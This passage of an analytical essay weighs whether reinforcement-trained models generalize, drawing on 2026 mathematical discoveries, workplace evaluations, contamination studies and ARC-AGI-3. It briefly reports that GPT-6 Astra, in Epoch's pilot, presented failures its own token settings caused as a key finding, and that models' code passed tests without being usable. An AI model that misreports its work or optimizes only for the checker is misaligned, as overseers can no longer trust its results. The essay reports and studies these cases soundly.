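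### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős did better for large n by using a finer grid. If neighbouring grid points are 1/√65 apart, every point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of exactly 1, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². With the best spacings, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

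In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that its researchers were testing on a collection of Erdős's problems.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries put more pairs of points at the same distance. It built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space and flattened it onto the plane. To prove that suitable number systems exist, it used class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but were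 surprised that the tools mattered for a question about points in a plane.

The model therefore used old tools in what appears to be a new way. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The number theorist Arul Shankar was more impressed and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". The two men may only disagree about whether an unexpected connection between two fields counts as an idea. A model that worked only by finding the most similar problem it had seen should have tried techniques from other geometry problems, so the connection is evidence against that version of the lookup picture. The evidence would be stronger if the connection had been entirely new, but Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who studied the proof, said that she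 and her colleagues recognized very similar ideas in earlier papers, which the model hadn't credited.

### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial to compute each new number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two different points that are close enough together always have different outputs. The conjecture is that any two different points then have different outputs, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map reverses the first.

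In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

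The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third number in the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the first point it equals 0 because x = 0, and at the second it equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

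Mathematicians later explained the map through a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different inputs give the product (x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear polynomial. A small change to the polynomials moves their roots only slightly, so nearby inputs can be told apart. The last step restricts the operation to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why that works.

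A person could have found the example by this route, since most of the ingredients are elementary. It isn't clear whether Claude did, because its reasoning apparently hasn't been published. But it had no stored answer to retrieve. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that its author asked Claude about the conjecture's history a couple of days after the discovery, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, which is what it had learned from text.

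### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It holds that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

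*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the method, which descends from a technique Sergei Stepanov used to prove a related statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's technique counts points by building a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes ten times at every point, there are at most ten points. With ordinary whole numbers, vanishing "ten times" has no obvious meaning. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetitions with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing way of carrying functions from one kind of symmetry to another.

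This is a more ambitious kind of recombination than applying a known theorem in a new place. The model had to recognize what the repeated zeros accomplished in the old proof and find something else that could accomplish it. But Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work took about six weeks, so outsiders can't easily separate Claude's judgement about which paths to follow from Alpöge's.

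The proof also relies heavily on earlier mathematics. Rubinstein's guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), includes a list of the published results that the proof uses. Anthropic acknowledged that a result about the function's zeros, which Claude had produced in August, also drew heavily on a recent line of research.

Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Even their more readable edition has only 300,000. Claude had evidently found a correct proof before it found a short one, which suggests great persistence. But persistence couldn't have produced a valid proof without some way of choosing what to try.

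### Historical ciphers

Models also solved old problems outside mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models broke dozens of historical ciphers, the news agency AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

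Trying every key wouldn't have worked, because even a cipher that only swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible keys. A codebreaker has to guess part of the key, read the fragments it produces and revise the guess. Ruthenis thought models lacked this cycle of trying, checking and correcting when they matched problems to templates.

The basic techniques of codebreaking are centuries old, though, and a solution is usually easy to check because a wrong key turns a long message into gibberish. Developers can also generate and automatically grade any number of cipher puzzles, so the models may have practised on many of them. The solved ciphers show that the models' successes extend beyond mathematics, but not that models can do as well at tasks without a clear test of success.

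### Known techniques in well-trained fields

Skeptics can argue, as they do about models' success at the Mathematical Olympiad, that the models combined known techniques in fields where training was heaviest. The unit distance problem gives this argument some support. Most experts believed Erdős and spent their effort trying to prove him right. Wood told Scientific American that if the mathematicians who studied the model's proof had spent the same time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one, a claim that is easier to believe now that the answer is known. Daniel Litt, who helped verify the proof, thinks the model was lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly direct approach, though he suspects such cases may not be rare. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians consulted, attributes the success partly to stamina, because a model can pursue a long and unpromising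 calculation without getting overwhelmed.

People who think most of what language models can do comes from imitation also contrast them with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In about three days of training, it surpassed knowledge that human players had built up over centuries. Reinforcement learning has done nothing comparable for language models, which get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

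The difference is partly due to the subject, since Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games, each with a clear winner. The comparison also concerns originality, which is separate from generality. AlphaZero discovered a great deal about Go, but none of it would help to decode a letter. A language model that discovers little but can apply existing knowledge to almost any problem would be far closer to a general reasoner.

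Another argument rests on how long people need to learn from each kind of discovery. A teenager who takes up number theory needs many years to reach the research frontier, and she could not have understood her later notes when she began. Mathematicians who already had the background needed far less time to understand the unit distance proof. OpenAI's team gave the problem to the model about two weeks before the announcement. By the time of the announcement, outside experts had written *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon and Bloom, 2026), which includes a simplified and somewhat more general version of the proof. On this argument, the model added one fact to an existing body of ideas.

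That seems a fair description of the unit distance result. But how quickly people can understand a result is a poor guide to how hard it was to find, as the Jacobian counterexample shows, and most human papers also add small steps to existing ideas. Thomas Bloom, who helped write the companion paper, asked himself whether the proof had improved our understanding of geometry and gave a qualified yes. The proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than mathematicians had suspected.

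Even if the solutions only combine known techniques, like Cunningham's common subtasks, there are far too many combinations for training to cover. A system that finds one that works, drawing on distant fields, can use procedures in ways it never practised. The successes are harder to explain if each of a model's procedures works only near the situations that trained it. They don't show whether models can build new procedures when the known ones are not enough.

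A proof would count against the reply if experts needed months to learn its central concept and then used that concept to solve other problems. The Riemann proof might turn out to be an example. Two days after its release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them. If mathematicians extract a new theory from the proof, it will be much harder to describe the model as rearranging what it had read. The reply will remain plausible if they find a very long route through familiar theorems instead.

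Success in a field with few written examples and no automatic checking would be even stronger evidence against the situation-specific view, because heavy training could not explain it. Litt's point about luck also implies that if models succeed mainly where experts overlooked a known tool, their discoveries should become rarer as they use up those cases.

### The record in ordinary work

The same generation of models has trouble with work that many competent employees do every week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own tasks and grades them as it would grade its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On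 research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

These percentages give the share of requirements that a model met, so a manager would still send back work that scored 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one mistake from Epoch's previous round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because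 Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

OpenAI found a similar spread in its own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

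A model did very well at choosing experiments, which might seem to depend on judgement more than either of these tasks. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. The researchers found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

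This is compatible with Epoch's findings. A model can choose the next experiment well but fail to notice that its own setup is broken, and *TasteVal* had a separate agent run the experiments. Epoch also judged whether the finished work would be useful to an employer, a broader requirement than making progress on a research problem.

### Why both pictures predict an uneven profile

The lookup picture predicts an uneven record, but a general reasoner would also have one if it knew more about some tasks than others. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks when it has the knowledge they require, and none when it doesn't. It would match OpenAI's figures of 79% on the monitoring tasks and 25% on the serving tasks if it had the necessary knowledge for 88% of the first group and 28% of the second. The lookup picture fits the same figures if the model's monitoring skill was trained well and its serving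 skill poorly. The serving tasks may also be harder, in which case neither explanation is needed.

People also perform unevenly. A brilliant mathematician who joined Epoch would probably make some bad charts at first because she wouldn't know its style. To tell missing knowledge from missing ability, one can supply the knowledge and see whether the work improves. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, and the model still crammed too much information into its own. This counts against the idea that models lack only knowledge of an employer's habits, though it is a single design task. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token limit is also hard to attribute to missing knowledge, since a researcher who found that a fifth of the runs had produced nothing would normally look for a fault first.

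A narrower explanation is that training improves only what the checker measures, not the rest of the job. An older experiment, METR's *Research Update* (2025), fits this well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes to real software projects passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when the evaluators examined some of the changes by hand, they found none that a project could accept without further work. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests would produce this gap, but a capable programmer who hadn't been told about a project's other standards might produce it too.

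The gap between checkable results and usable work may be closing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test appeared. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, where automatic checking is difficult. The improvement could come from better general methods or from added training in these fields, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

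### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

Even a clear demonstration of general reasoning wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had produced it. OpenAI wrote that the model behind the unit distance proof wasn't trained specifically for mathematics, but a general-purpose model could still have been trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems. The training recipes are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how different any of these achievements were from what the models had been trained on.

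Differences between companies are equally hard to interpret. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. This could be because OpenAI used more mathematical training environments or because its pretraining data contained more mathematics.

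Some of the gains may not come from training. The Center for AI Safety tested the newer models with better agent software than the older ones, so the rise in its index doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Using more computing power when running a model can also help it find a long proof without changing its parameters.

Developers could learn more by giving the same open problems to the base model, but the comparison would be hard to interpret. The unit distance model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning, and a base model would almost certainly fail at some point in any task that long. Its failure wouldn't show whether later training had taught a new method or only made familiar steps more reliable.

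## How to test for transferable capability

Open problems make poor routine tests because nobody can control how hard they are or how much they differ from a model's training data. Researchers mostly use benchmarks instead and keep the test questions out of the training set. A high score then shows that the model hasn't just memorized the answers, but it doesn't show that the model can reason about other kinds of problems. Similarly, a student who has drilled forty types of problems can pass an exam of new questions because they all belong to those types.

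### When new questions resemble the old ones

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then gave both copies the test. They used reinforcement learning for both. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set |
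|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the test questions themselves added at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are too similar for the test to measure generalization. A model can gain 23 points on HeadQA by adapting to the kinds of questions in that dataset, and a reader may mistake the gain for better general reasoning.

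The result also counts against the simplest lookup view, that reinforcement learning just stores the answers to its training questions. The copy trained on the MATH test still got 26% of those questions wrong. A tenth of the training set was enough to raise the MATH score to 73.6%, which suggests that training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

Average scores can hide differences too. The team divided MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained one copy on each. The copies' averages over all five levels were nearly identical, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the other four copies trailed the one that had trained there by about 9%, compared with less than 3% on the easiest level. (Each specialist was answering its own training problems, which probably exaggerates the gaps.)

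### Contaminated questions and weak baselines

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can turn recall into an apparent gain in reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for it by giving models only the first 60% of each question and letting them continue:

| Test | Model | Reproduced the rest exactly | Gave the correct answer |
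|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen answered more than half of the MATH-500 questions without seeing how they ended, but it couldn't do this with questions published after its release. Its score on MATH-500 also rose when researchers rewarded its answers at random. Random rewards carry no information about which reasoning works, so the model can't have learned better reasoning from them.

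Wu and colleagues attribute this effect to the limits on each update, for example 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. Random rewards raise and lower a token's probability equally often until it passes one of these limits. After that, only updates back toward the old probability take effect. A token that started at 85% can never pass the upper limit, because 1.2 × 85% is 102%, so only decreases can be blocked. On balance, random rewards therefore make likely tokens likelier, including those of a memorized solution.

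The team then generated random arithmetic expressions, which Qwen couldn't have seen, and trained the model on 700 of them at a time. With accurate rewards, its score rose steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a real gain on problems the model hasn't already seen, at least in arithmetic.

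This audit casts doubt on one result described earlier, in which a smaller Qwen model gained 32 points on MATH-500 after training on eight science problems. It doesn't explain why base models catch up when they get many attempts, because one of the clearest examples came from Minerva, and the Qwen models in the audit could complete fewer than 1% of its questions.

An apparent gain can also come from a starting score that is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most of them reported lower scores for the models before this training than other evaluations did. A model can lose points because the prompt has an unsuitable format, the grading software fails to recognize its answers, or a length limit cuts them off. Training may then raise the score by teaching the model to cope with these conditions, which can be mistaken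 for better reasoning.

One of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, whereas several other evaluations found about 64%. The paper reported gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 28.8 points from correct ones. Measured from 64%, those gains would be about 6 and 14 points.

This subtraction assumes that a better evaluation would raise only the untrained model's score. In the discussion under *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a commenter pointed out that a better evaluation might raise every score by 15 points. The critics agreed that re-testing every model would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the trained ones weren't available. Wu and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. They found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the questions were in the official chat format. Much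 of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without that format.

### Tests on which the two pictures disagree

Better baselines and clean questions make a gain more believable, but they don't show how far it extends. For that, researchers need tests on which a collection of situation-specific responses and a general reasoner should behave differently:

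| Test | Situation-specific responses | General reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Change a rule in a familiar task | Accuracy falls sharply even on easy problems | Accuracy falls about as much as people's does |
| Require a familiar algorithm in a strange programming language | The model fails although the prompt explains the language | The model works out the program from the explanation |
| Make the usual heuristics lose a game | The model keeps losing | The model loses at first, then changes its strategy |
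| Leave a subject out of pretraining and teach it later | The model needs many examples of each type of problem | The model needs an explanation and a few exercises |
| Move gradually away from the training data | Gains from training soon disappear | Gains from training shrink slowly |
| Count the attempts needed to learn a new task | Hundreds or thousands | About as many as people need |

Rare tasks are often hard as well, and this complicates almost every test in the table. To test Cunningham's prediction that models would struggle with slightly altered chess, one could vary the rules and the difficulty separately. Suppose that in the altered game, knights move three squares forward and one to the side instead of two and one. The figures below are invented:

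| | Standard chess (common) | Altered knights (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move (easy) | People 90%, model 95% | People 85%, model 50% |
| Checkmate in three moves (hard) | People 40%, model 70% | People 35%, model 15% |

The new rule lowers people's scores by 5 points at either level of difficulty, so it makes the problems only slightly harder. It lowers the model's scores by 45 points on the easy problems and 55 on the hard ones. This model handles difficulty better than people do and unfamiliarity much worse, as the lookup picture predicts. A general reasoner with the same results in standard chess might score 90% on the easy problems and 65% on the hard ones with the altered knights. Comparing only the easy standard problems with the hard altered ones would show the model's score falling by 80 points, but not how much of the fall came from the new rule.

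Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in mathematics by rewriting MATH problems to include a false rule, for example that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, not 14. After reinforcement learning, their seven-billion-parameter model solved 74.8% of ordinary problems but only 41.2% of the altered ones, and in one answer it ignored the new order of operations. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5% unsolvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop. But these scores don't show that reinforcement learning made the model rigid. Showing that would require the same model's scores before training, and people's scores would show how much harder the altered problems are.

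### Strange programming languages

Han and colleagues kept the algorithm familiar and changed the language. They used BF, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, in which a program runs along paths on a grid. Their prompts explained the rules and included worked examples. The printing scores in the table are for prompts with ten examples:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Print a two-letter word in BF | 13% | 65% |
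| Copy five characters in BF | 0% | 95% |
| Sort five items in BF | 0% | 1% |
| Print a two-letter word in Befunge | 100% | 93% |
| Generate Fibonacci numbers in Befunge | 0% | 0% |
| Calculate a factorial in Befunge | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o1 was the only one of the six models that had gone through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its large lead in BF suggests that such training can help with unfamiliar material. But it had no such lead in Befunge, and its training may have differed from GPT-4o's in other ways.

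The sorting failures are weaker evidence of narrow skill than they seem. Sorting takes a single command in Python, but a BF programmer has to build each comparison out of steps that add or subtract 1. Someone who had just read the rules would probably struggle too. Han and colleagues made the task both unfamiliar and much harder, and without results from people, nobody can tell which change mattered more.

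### Misleading heuristics and missing subjects

A test can also use a game in which a model's existing habits lead to worse play, as in the earlier example of chess rules that make the centre a bad place to be. For comparison, the test needs two versions of chess. One could remove any piece standing on one of the four central squares at the end of a turn, and the other could do the same for four squares at the edge, where few players want to put pieces. Both versions are equally strange, so the number of extra games a player needs to adjust to the first would measure how strongly the old habits persist.

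A relearning test checks whether a model can rebuild knowledge it lacks. A developer could remove trigonometry from the pretraining data and later teach it from a textbook. If the model needed 500 exercises to learn the subject before reinforcement learning on other subjects, but only 50 afterwards, that training would have improved its ability to learn a subject it had never practised.

Deleting knowledge of a subject from a finished model would take less compute, but if the model then relearned the subject quickly, the deletion might just have been incomplete. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem but requires a new pretraining run for each subject. Thorough filtering is also hard, because a subject like trigonometry appears in texts about surveying, music and video games.

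### Grading tasks by distance from the training data

Researchers can rarely inspect a frontier model's training data, but in chess they can estimate how familiar a position is. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 500 positions of each of three kinds. The table gives the share of illegal moves when the models reasoned as little as their settings allowed:

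| Position | How the researchers chose it | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | It occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Near | Each side makes ten random legal moves, and the result isn't in the database | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random | Kings and up to ten other pieces per side stand on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so someone who has learned them should be able to find a legal move on any board. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence that the models generalize poorly. Some of Claude's failures came from a length limit, which 40% of its answers on random boards reached. Without those answers, its illegal-move rate was still 54%. A random position can also begin with the player in check, which makes most moves illegal, so some boards are harder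 than others.

The apparent effect of reasoning depends on whether one compares errors by ratio or by difference. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of about 0.5 pawns' worth of advantage per move in familiar chess positions and 8.5 in random ones. With moderate reasoning, it lost about 0.1 and 3.0. The ratio of random to familiar losses rose from 16 to 25, and the researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. But the difference fell from about eight pawns to three, so one could equally say that reasoning helped most in the random positions, where memorization could help least.

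Random positions are probably also harder in themselves. Lc0, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss was nearly fourteen times as large in the kind of position it played worst as in the kind it played best.

Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem of difficulty by comparing the same model before and after training. They trained it on 2,000 closely related, mostly mathematical problems, then tested it on five groups of problems at increasing distances from these. They measured distance with software that represents texts as points in space, placing those with similar meanings close together. Scores rose by 7.25 points in the nearest group and by 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points in the next three, but fell by 2.5 points in the farthest.

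A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems in a group of 80, so the training may have done no harm. The steady decline is more convincing evidence that training on a narrow range of problems has local effects, especially since a smaller model showed it too.

### ARC-AGI

All of these tests become more informative if researchers also count how much practice a model needs, which is the purpose of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the three versions:

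| Version | Task | Defence against memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid | Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from private puzzles |
| 2 (2025) | Do the same with several interacting rules or steps | As in version 1 |
| 3 (2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions | The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones |

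People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI and five minutes for one in the second. For years, larger base models scored little better on the first version. Scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. This is evidence that reasoning training added something that more pretraining had not, although developers may also have trained those models on similar puzzles.

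A weakness of the first two versions was that their public and private puzzles were of the same general kind, so a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. A team from NVIDIA did this on a modest scale and won the 2025 competition with 24% on version 2. It trained a four-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles and let it train further during the test. The foundation believes that frontier models have also learned from a lot of ARC-like data, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes the fact that Gemini 3 had learned the puzzles' colour code.

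Version 3 therefore changed the format. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer. Nothing explains the controls or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and symbols such as keys or flowers, and tried to make the games unlike existing video games and each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

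The score depends on how many moves a player needs. Roughly,

level score = (moves by a typical successful person ÷ moves by the model)²

with a limit for unusually short solutions. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing only the first one earns at most 1/15 of the marks, or 6.7%. A very low score can therefore hide some ability, because a model may understand the early levels and fail later, or finish levels slowly.

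### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation launched version 3 in March 2026, no frontier model scored more than 0.5%. The scores then rose quickly:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
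| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The November figures for the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% and the 97.7% without naming the setup. The 97.7% probably belongs in the last column, because it is far above Fable's standard score.

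In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself after each move. The other setup preserves its private reasoning and summarizes long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the later 99.9% score to the same kind of help.

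That headline goes too far. The adapted setup supplies memory but no hints about the games, and a person who forgot all her thoughts after every move would also play badly. Other setups contain hints. In an early experiment, a setup built by people who had studied a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation's standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the setup with memory seems fairer for finding out what one model can learn.

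Memory can't explain most of the rise, because the models themselves clearly improved at this kind of task. Scores in the standard setup went from under 1% to 79% in about eight months. With memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on harder private games in September.

Models may have improved on these games because developers trained them on similar ones. The 25 public games show the format, and a company could generate thousands more and check automatically whether the player has won. Outsiders can't rule this out, even if the test games are private, because a model can learn habits that work across such games, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. Counting the moves a model needs to win doesn't help either, because the count excludes practice before the test. A model that had practised on a million similar games would still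 seem to learn a new one quickly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides better evidence for general learning. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. Stored responses couldn't produce this behaviour, although practice on similar games could have taught it to model games this way.

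The test's designers also found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected that even a model that solved the games would need far more exploration than people. The finding may partly explain why the scores rose so abruptly, since a moderate improvement in working out the rules can turn many failed levels into efficient solutions.

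Other results also show that a model can do well on the old format and badly on the new one. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2, but 2.6% on version 3. We would expect this drop if its skill at grid puzzles came from training on grid puzzles. But the games in version 3 also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't require.

Both general learning and familiarity with the format probably contributed to the frontier models' scores. The same models also solved open problems and old ciphers in 2026, so game training alone would leave much of their progress unexplained. But no model's score on version 3 shows how quickly it would learn a task in a format its developers had never seen. ARC Prize notes that even a perfect score doesn't prove that a system has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules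 and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

Measuring efficiency in moves also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, and its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Whether these costs are moderate depends on how much solving the problem is worth.

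### What a convincing test needs

Both the format and the questions of the test have to stay secret. Suppose an outside group invents 60 families of tasks, such as a card game with strange scoring, a small artificial language and a machine with unlabelled levers. Developers hand over their finished models before the group reveals anything. The group uses each family only once, because a company that runs its own model can record the tasks the model receives. If the group wants to grade the families by how much they differ from common training tasks, it must do so before it sees any scores.

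The test's precision depends more on the number of task families than on the number of questions, because a model that misunderstands one task in a family will probably fail the others for the same reason. If a model masters half of 60 families, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, however many questions each family contains. With ten families, it would be about 31 points.

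Each family should include easy and hard problems, and the group should check that guessing doesn't work. ARC-AGI-3 tested random play for up to a million moves per game and rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries. The group would also need to look for cleverer shortcuts, such as estimating the answer's length instead of finding the answer.

Ordinary people should attempt the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions and the same opportunity to take notes. The human results must include the attempts of those who gave up. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 70% therefore falls short of the best human players but probably does better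 than a typical tester.

To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, the group would also need a copy of each model from just before that stage. If the training taught general methods, the later version should learn new task families in fewer attempts than the earlier one, even families unlike anything it practised. If the training taught situation-specific responses, that advantage should disappear in the least familiar families, including those that people find easy.
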